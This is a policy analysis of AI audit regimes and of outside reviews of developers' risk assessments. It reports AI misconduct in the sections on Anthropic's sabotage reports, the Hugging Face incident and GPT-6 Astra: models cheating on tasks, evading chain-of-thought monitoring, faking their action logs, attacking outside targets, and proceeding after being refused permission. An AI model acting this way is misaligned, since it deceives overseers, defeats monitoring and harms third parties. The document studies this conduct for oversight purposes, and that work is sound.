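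SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks, has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. Applicants also submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. A verification organization can charge its client market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing verification organizations.

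Of the state laws, this one comes closest to creating a body that could carry out a soundness check, because its criteria cover assessing risk as well as compliance. But developers can ignore it. Each organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but doesn't have to report what it found at any developer.

The law does offer companies one incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under a recognized standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. That may appeal to careful developers, but also to a developer that expects to be sued and wants a favorable report on file.

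AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these auditors must register with the same agency before they can work, starting on 1 January 2029. To register, they describe themselves, their certifications and their standard procedure, but they don't have to pass a competence test.

The rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor can't check its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the client. It can't assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals can't look for a job with the client while they are auditing it, but they can take one as soon as they finish. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks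 the rules, and auditors can't punish staff who report violations to the state.

An auditor must also describe the limits of its audit, including any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. This is probably the most useful requirement in either California law, since it would let a reader tell whether a clean result came from a thorough audit or a restricted one. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

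Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step toward audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Europe: outside evaluators and how to score them

European rules emphasize testing more. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. They can also skip it if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none, but then they have to allow for the extra uncertainty in their risk estimates. They include any available evaluators' reports in the model report, so the AI Office sees them even if the public doesn't.

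The AI Office is working out who counts as qualified and independent. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on both qualities. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes the workshop. It says evaluators should know the field they are testing, such as biology, have the skills to run the tests, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants wanted the scoring clarified and made suggestions on the criteria for financial and management independence.

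Financial independence will be hard to score, because any evaluator paid by a provider has a financial tie to it. The AI Office will have to decide how much of an evaluator's income can come from one provider before the evaluator's score drops. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

The scores would apply to evaluators that providers engage. They don't cover the scientific panel or the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations, according to the European Commission's invitation to the workshop. The scores could still make the Code's second exception harder to abuse, since a provider claiming it had found no suitable evaluator would have to explain why it passed over those with good scores.

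The other weak point is access. External evaluators can typically only send a model requests and read its answers, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) noted in its comments on the draft EU rules for evaluations. They can't inspect the model's weights or what happens inside it as it runs. With that access, an evaluator can show that a model gives dangerous help, but failing to get such help is weak evidence that nobody else could.

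### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, and an independent board committee to oversee both. Each also promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

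The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, this is also a consistency check. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the accord's four points requires publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves.

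Having the auditor report to the board is better than having it answer to the managers who want to release the model. A board committee whose directors are willing to delay a launch could act on a bad report faster than any regulator, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it had.

Administration officials have since met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A new federal "Super Intelligence Force", created on 4 October, must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

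The accord probably won't replace the audit in Illinois. SB 315 lets a developer follow a federal standard instead only if that standard includes incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's, and the accord has no rules on reporting incidents.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories had already promised more. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

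METR's October review of Anthropic is at most a partial test of using independent auditors as judges, because it covered one question at one company and its terms let Anthropic make redactions. Under the pledges, each company settles for itself the questions that the AI Office will raise at its January workshop.

Either company could make its promise enforceable by writing it into its safety framework. Under SB 53, a developer that promised permanent evaluators in its framework and then removed them could face a penalty, unless it had amended the framework first.

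| | Must the developer use an outsider? | What the outsider judges | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the act and with the developer's own framework | The public and the state, with the developer's redactions |
| California SB 813 | No | The model's risks | Not specified |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The client |
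| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | The AI Office |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The company's board committee |

### When the client is in charge

In all five schemes the developer chooses the outsider and usually pays for the work. The pressure to keep a client happy may be worse in AI than in accounting, because a large accounting firm can afford to lose a client, while an AI auditor has only a handful of possible clients.

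The developer can also influence the result without pressuring anyone. If it sets the scope, it can ask about biological weapons and leave out the model's ability to evade monitoring. If it controls access, it can offer two weeks with a filtered version of the model. If it controls publication, it can release a good report and withhold a bad one. SB 315 deals with the scope and most of the publication problem, but it leaves the choice of auditor to the developer.

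The best evidence on how much that choice matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in several ways:

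- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had other engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

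The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. It does suggest that bad incentives can corrupt a whole audit system even when every required report arrives on time. A ban on result-based fees, which Illinois and SB 813 both have, is unlikely to prevent this, because a plant or developer that can hire a different auditor next year can influence the result without such a fee.

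Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat design. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. The legislature would have to amend SB 315, under which the developer retains the auditor. Regulators could also repeat some checks. The AI Office, for example, could use its own evaluations to re-test a sample of the results that providers' evaluators reported.

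The comparison only partly holds for AI, though. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and instruments to measure it, so an auditor's reading was either right or wrong. A second team could check in much the same way whether a model's filters block 95% of dangerous requests, but it would have more trouble checking whether a model is below a threshold for novel weapons if the developer never defined what would cross it.

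### The case for letting developers choose

Developers and their defenders argue that few outsiders could do this work better than the company's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier AI developers, writes that third-party assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". It argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods and specialized expertise. This is a fair reason to have both kinds of assessment, and hardly anyone proposes abolishing internal testing, but it doesn't explain why the internal team should pick its own auditor.

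The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. The AI Office selected 20 organizations for its workshop on evaluators, which isn't a count of the whole field but suggests that it is small. Random assignment would make little sense if only three auditors were qualified and two of them had recently advised the company. A fixed list of vetted auditors who rotate between developers would be more realistic at first, and stable fees would help the list grow.

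Frequent releases also make auditing harder. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 5.5 after seven weeks, and at that pace a company would release about seven models between annual audits. An auditor who had to approve each one could delay useful products, and a rushed approval would provide little assurance. Annual audits avoid the delay by examining the developer's process rather than each release, but a bad assessment can then stand for months. Embedded evaluators would be better because they could follow the work as it happens.

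Defenders also worry about secrecy. Test results on biological weapons could help someone build one, and every outsider with access to a model's weights might leak them, deliberately or by accident. A developer may also speak more freely to a reviewer it trusts than to one sent by a state office. SB 315 addresses the risk of leaks with on-site reading and limits on notes. A regulator could address the lack of trust by letting a developer object to an auditor for good reason, much as the Commission's rules allow for its own experts.

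The need for secrecy can justify redacting a test protocol or a list of dangerous questions. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the auditor's conclusion on whether the assessment was adequate, which can be stated in one sentence without revealing how to build a weapon.

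## What outside reviewers have found in developers' assessments

Since 2025, outside reviewers have published detailed opinions on several risk assessments by Anthropic and OpenAI. They mostly agreed with the developer's conclusion but often found the argument for it weak. Their findings depended on what the developer showed them, and the developer usually had some control over what the reviewers published.

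### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of "sabotage risk" from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which is the risk that a model with harmful goals acts on them in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with Anthropic's research might deliberately do poor safety work or hide a weakness in code for a later model to use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic wrote it as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose, and released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

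METR had about two months to review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A small team received the unredacted draft on 20 August, along with sample data from Anthropic's tests, and could question staff in a shared chat channel. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on, for instance that Anthropic had not trained the model to appear less capable than it was. To check Anthropic's answers, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that employee's account broadly matched the company's.

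The checklist led to the most useful finding. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. That doesn't work well if training has taught the model to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic was hiding this. Its staff seem to have been mistaken about their own training process.

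METR's published review of Anthropic's report lists 9 minor and 3 significant disagreements, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier version. Anthropic had revised its report in response to many of the earlier disagreements, though METR also added some new ones. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 could perhaps pursue harmful goals without writing down any reasoning about them, in which case Anthropic's tests might miss it. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognized its tests as tests. Recognizing a test, known as evaluation awareness, may lead a model to behave better than it otherwise would. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

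A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication, and METR reports that the company changed nothing. METR also found Anthropic's redactions justified, but asked the company to summarize some of the withheld information about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, and Anthropic did so.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic produced two assessments covering a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One was again about sabotage. The other was a general Risk Report, which included a section arguing that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR published its review of the sabotage report in March and its review of the R&D section in May.

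Both assessments relied on the same small survey. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show it was below a threshold. Anthropic therefore asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to the Risk Report, none believed the model met the threshold.

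Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several faults in them:

- The most reassuring answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the company's next safety level. A table heading also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people toward a reassuring answer.
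- Anthropic contacted only the employees who had given worrying answers, and asked them to clarify.
- METR's earlier experiments had found that people judge AI's effect on their own work badly.

The result was also less clear than Anthropic had reported. Its system card had disclosed that five of the 16 employees first gave a worrying answer, with three thinking a replacement was likely and two thinking it was already possible. METR wrote in March that all five had changed their minds after Anthropic contacted them. During the second review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a no (METR, 2026). METR expected the company to correct the report, and dropped the point from an updated version of its review.

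METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR said AI systems could speed up progress dangerously without full automation, for example by running every experiment while people only chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it thought the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so nobody could have used it to decide whether releasing the model was safe. With only the original report to rely on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

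According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements with the argument. It thought that the survey could not reliably catch a dangerous new capability, and that Anthropic had not examined evaluation awareness closely enough to trust its tests of the model's behavior. METR had seen misbehavior that those tests missed, including cheating by Opus 4.6 in 19 runs of METR's own tasks. It found cheating in five runs by the previous model, though it used different methods to catch cheating in the two models.

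METR also learned things that the public report did not show. Anthropic told it that one test of the model's ability to secretly carry out a forbidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it a little more suspicious that other tests in the report had unnoticed faults.

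Anthropic revised the sabotage report within a week of receiving METR's draft. The revision settled two significant disagreements and six minor ones but left several others, including those about evaluation awareness and the survey. For both assessments, METR published a review of the original and a review of the expected revision, and METR (2026) recommended reading the review of the original. Readers can see what the developer changed by comparing the two reviews, as they could with the EPA's letters on the two NorthMet drafts.

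### METR's marks and the EPA's grid

METR marks each major claim in an assessment on three scales. "Adequacy of information" is about whether the developer presents its evidence clearly and completely. "Analytical rigor" is about whether the reasoning supports the claim. The third scale is whether METR itself agrees. Counting the marks in the three reviews gives this picture:

| Review | Claims | Rigor sufficient | Significant problems with rigor | Agreed | Mostly agreed | Uncertain |
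|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 (final version) | 16 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 (original version) | 15 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Automated R&D, Opus 4.6 (updated version) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind 14 of the 36 claims, but with the presentation of the evidence for only three. It didn't reject any claim outright. The rise between the first two rows is partly because METR marked the pilot report after Anthropic had already fixed many of its problems. It is probably also because the models have become more capable. In 2025 METR could accept a weak argument about hidden goals because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much with them, and it is harder to make that case for each new model.

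The EPA rated information and analysis together, with one number from 1 to 3. METR's separate scales are more informative because a developer can be completely open about evidence that doesn't prove its point. METR also marks each claim, which shows readers where an argument is weakest, whereas the EPA gave one number to a draft of several hundred pages. But METR gives no overall mark, and it doesn't report whether a second group of reviewers would have given the same marks. Inconsistent grading was one of the complaints that ended the EPA's system.

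On its third scale, METR only gives its opinion on whether the developer's claims are true, whereas the EPA's letters could amount to advice not to go ahead with a project. In all three METR reviews, the models were already on the market.

METR also gives its lowest mark less readily than the EPA gave a 3. It calls a problem "critical" only if the problem is severe enough that METR disagrees with the main conclusion. The R&D section got the middle mark even though METR thought its evidence didn't establish the conclusion, because METR had other reasons to believe the conclusion. METR acknowledged that without those reasons it would probably have asked for much more information, and called some of the problems critical if the answers fell short. The EPA's 3, which came without letters and left the project unjudged, would have been a fairer mark for the R&D section. A reader who looks only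 at METR's tables could think the section had passed.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its account of the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR published an investigation it had conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They started with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

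The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and some of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident. The reviewers concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that their cheating would look legitimate.

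On this basis, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attack as an elaborate cover-up. OpenAI also writes that the agents worried about the scoring, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The difference still matters for assessing the next model, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. The reviewers also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions and that about 7% of the records contained small falsified passages. Developers use such records as evidence in risk assessments.

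Of the two accounts, only OpenAI's covers how the company missed the problem. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and accessing the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant it was that the team had seen this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

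The METR and Redwood researchers could not check any of this, because OpenAI set the scope of their work. It gave them seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, how OpenAI investigated and whether its fixes were good enough. Those are mostly the questions a regulator would ask. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI says one of its own security alerts on 19 July started the investigation that connected its agents to the attack a day later. The outside review can't settle that disagreement. OpenAI says it also worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident.

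The reviewers covered one subject that OpenAI left out, the instructions it gave the agents. Forlini noticed that the company had not published them, and METR asked about them in its seven questions.

The researchers also couldn't run the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the analysis agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and that it couldn't rule out that they had lied.

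OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the review. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the researchers' private report to OpenAI had more than 100. It also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some edits in response. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. In a footnote, METR admits it knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting, though it stands by its findings. METR doesn't take money from the companies it reviews, so the pressure on it comes from its need for access.

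It is hard to say what OpenAI changed because of the review. The company announced stricter isolation of its tests, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of models' reasoning, but these followed from its own investigation, and METR did not evaluate them. The review's clearest effect was that OpenAI released much more data each time the reviewers showed they needed it.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. METR had less access than this at OpenAI, where it could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model that led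 the attack, and where its scope excluded how the behavior arose in training.

### GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's tests and the British ones

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. In the system card, OpenAI called it stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope" and better aligned, meaning more likely to act as its developer and users intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

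OpenAI called Astra better than Sol at respecting its limits, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different result when it tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated attack on outside targets that nobody had asked it to attack, compared with 6.3% for Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

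Both results can be right. OpenAI measured how often Astra misbehaved in ordinary coding work, while AISI measured what it did in security tests where attacking someone else's software could help it reach its goal. A model can become more reliable on most tasks and also more willing, or just more able, to go too far on a few difficult ones. AISI's result is more relevant to judging catastrophic risk, because the assessment is supposed to rule out rare, severe cases. But AISI tested the model without filters, so its figures don't measure how often the version on sale would complete such an attack.

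*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's system card discloses independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain free software and created fake identities. Sometimes it asked for permission and carried on without getting it. Socket criticizes OpenAI for leaving these findings out of the launch announcement. People who read only the announcement would have seen OpenAI's favorable opinion but not the best evidence against it.

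OpenAI itself also reported that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their chain of thought, though it said this finding came largely from tests in which it had told the model to try. The finding somewhat weakens OpenAI's favorable results, since a low count of misbehavior is less reliable when a model is harder to monitor.

AISI published its results on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. AISI doesn't depend on OpenAI for income, but it probably needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release and without its filters.

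OpenAI judged its GPT-6 Astra model at least as strictly as the outside evaluator Irregular did. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest category in its framework. According to Socket, a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across well-defended systems on its own, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 94% for Sol, and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may define a hardened target differently, but Irregular's results alone would not obviously have put Astra in the top category.

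### Which reviews reach the public

In all three of its reviews of Anthropic, METR agreed with the main conclusion. This does not show that developers' conclusions are usually right, because Anthropic had a say in whether the reviews took place and whether they were published.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both reviews of Opus 4.6 but didn't use it. Its only redaction was one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR explains the veto as part of a pilot process and wants future agreements to cover redactions only. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which is a useful safeguard because people would at least have noticed a missing review if Anthropic had blocked a critical one.

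Developers that expect a bad result can also avoid a review by not inviting anyone. The companies that do invite reviewers are probably more careful than average, and they tend to offer the documents they are most prepared to defend. The Midas Project was not invited when it accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, so it could disagree in public but had no access to the evidence. Outside critics have usually had to either accept conditions to get good access or work from the published documents.

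Reviewers' expertise also limits what they can cover. METR reviewed only one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and agreed that R&D automation posed little risk. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, a field in which it says it lacks expertise. Its agreement is therefore no evidence about Anthropic's biology assessments, such as the one on Mythos 5.2.

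The reviews were also slow. METR published its opinion of the R&D section about three months after the report's date. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

Anthropic and METR have partly addressed the problem of redactions. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and to ask all reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR now opens some of its reports by stating whether the redacted material matters to its conclusions. The AI Office is asking whether embedded evaluators should have to do the same.

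METR also wrote an assessment itself, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. A reviewer that looks at four companies over the same month can compare them, and no company chooses which of its documents the reviewer reads. But all four took part voluntarily, so a developer with worse controls could have stayed out.

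## Who should judge: the arguments, tried on one weak assessment

Brindle AI is a fictitious developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue. On 1 February 2027 it releases a new model, and in the model report it concludes that the risk of the model helping with cyberattacks is acceptable. Its evidence is a test in which staff sent the model 400 dangerous requests with the company's filters switched on. The model helped with three.

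Brindle also tested the model with the filters off, and that version broke into 14 of 20 simulated company networks on its own. Someone who stole the model's weights or found a way around the filters would have something close to that version. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without its filters and found behavior that did not appear in OpenAI's tests on ordinary coding work. Brindle leaves the unfiltered test out of its report, so readers don't know it took place.

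The case depends on a few assumptions:

- Brindle trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, sells it in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.
- The laws stay as they were in December 2026, with New York's in force since 1 January.
- Brindle's safety framework promises to test every new model for cyber risk but doesn't mention filters.
- Nobody has been hurt, and no employee has told anyone about the missing test.

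### What would happen in each system

In California, Brindle posts the report on its website on release day and doesn't have to send the state a copy. Security researchers are the most likely to notice the gap, because they know a serious cyber test normally includes runs without filters. They can ask Brindle about it, but Brindle doesn't have to answer. If one of them complains to Attorney General Rob Bonta, he can open an investigation and subpoena the test records.

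With the records, Bonta would have a decent case. SB 53 requires the report to summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, so a report without the worst result may be incomplete. Brindle's conclusion may also be materially misleading, and the good-faith exception wouldn't help much, since the company had seen the unfiltered results. Brindle would probably reply that 14 simulated break-ins are no evidence of a billion-dollar attack, so the test had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If Bonta won, the penalty would be at most what Brindle earns in about 26 minutes, $1 million per violation.

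New York officials would see the same public report, but DIGIT might get another chance to notice the missing test. If Brindle's own staff use the model, the company must send DIGIT a summary of the risks from that use by 30 April, 88 days after the release. An official with a security background might wonder why the summary mentions no tests without filters. DIGIT can ask, but it can't make Brindle answer unless it first writes a regulation. Members of the public can report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT, as WRFA noted, but a missing test isn't an incident. Attorney General Letitia James could subpoena the records, and the maximum penalty would be $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

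The AI Office receives the full, unredacted report by 22 February, since the Code allows 15 business days after the release. In it, Brindle has to justify accepting the remaining risk and describe its safety margin. That is hard to do for cyberattacks without unfiltered results, so the gap should be easier to see than in the public version. The Office's safety unit also has the staff to notice it. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe.

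The AI Office can then demand the results of every cyber test that Brindle ran on the model. If Brindle leaves out the unfiltered ones again, the maximum fine is 3% of its turnover, or $600 million. The Office can also get access to the model and repeat the test itself. But it doesn't have to publish anything, and Brindle's customers may keep trusting the report.

Finally, if a US agency reviewed AI risk assessments the way the EPA reviewed impact statements until 2018, Brindle would file its report as a draft and the agency would have 45 days to comment. Brindle would therefore have to file by 18 December to release on 1 February. The reviewers would probably grade the report 3 (inadequate), because it doesn't assess a potentially significant risk, and ask for a new draft that covers the unfiltered model. They would publish the grade and their reasons, but they could not force Brindle to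 hand over the results, delay the release or pay a penalty.

| | Who gets the report, and when | Who could notice the gap | What they can demand | Published verdict | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The public, 1 February | Outside researchers | The Attorney General can subpoena the tests if he investigates | None, unless he sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The public, 1 February; DIGIT gets a summary on internal use by 30 April | Outside researchers, perhaps DIGIT | DIGIT: nothing without a new rule. The Attorney General can subpoena | Possibly a remark in DIGIT's 2028 annual report | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
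| European Union | The AI Office, by 22 February, unredacted | AI Office staff | All test results, and access to the model | Not required | $600 million |
| EPA-style review | The agency and the public, by 18 December | The agency's reviewers | Nothing, but they can ask for a new draft | A letter with a grade | None |

A court could count several violations in California or New York, but reaching the European maximum would take 600 violations at $1 million each.

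If Brindle never ran the unfiltered test, most of Bonta's case would fail, because Brindle would have fulfilled the vague promise in its framework, reported every result it had, and may have believed in good faith that its filters were enough. SB 53 therefore gives a developer that fears a bad result a reason not to test for one. If the AI Office asked for the results, Brindle could honestly answer that it had none. The Office would then have to run the test itself or argue that Brindle's testing fell short of the state of the art. The EPA-style grade would stay the same, since the reviewers judge what is in the draft and don't need to know why something is missing.

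### What developers know

The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams know their systems best. This is true of Brindle, but because it is the only party that knows about both tests, it can also choose which one to report.

Developers can also be wrong about their own systems. Anthropic was mistaken about its training process until METR asked for details. California alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". If California is right, the company that knew most about the models judged its precautions badly. No court has tested the allegation.

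The argument gives good reason for the developer to write the assessment but little reason to keep others from checking it, because a reviewer needs to know much less than the author. The EPA found many of the faults in the NorthMet draft just by reading it. A reader could likewise find the fault in Brindle's report by noticing that every cyber test was run with the filters on.

### Staff and pay

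Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned resources inadequate. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and wants strong AI laws, has similarly questioned whether existing US federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

| | Staff | Technical staff | Budget | Workload |
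|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's safety unit | More than 40, out of more than 140 in the whole office | Most of the unit | Unclear | About ten companies that received safety questions |
| DIGIT | One full-time hire by late September, plus existing department staff; final size not announced | Some staff with cybersecurity and AI experience, number not announced | $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act | Every large developer that registers |
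| Cal OES's work on AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Incident reports; it also receives internal-use summaries |
| EPA's reviewers of impact statements | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 176 drafts published in 2018 |

"Unclear" here means that the reviewers at Cal OES and the EPA are hard to separate from everyone else in the much larger organizations they work in, not that the information is secret.

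Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. The office had hired people from Google and the UK AI Security Institute, but at that point it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed the adviser. The trade site Forkast puts the total at roughly 165 staff, which may reflect later hiring or a different way of counting.

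If DIGIT's whole $10.4 million budget went on staff who cost $250,000 each, it would pay for about 40 people, or four for each of about ten companies. That isn't hopeless, but experts who can test frontier models may well cost more than that. The budget is also harder to judge because it has to pay for computer systems as well as staff.

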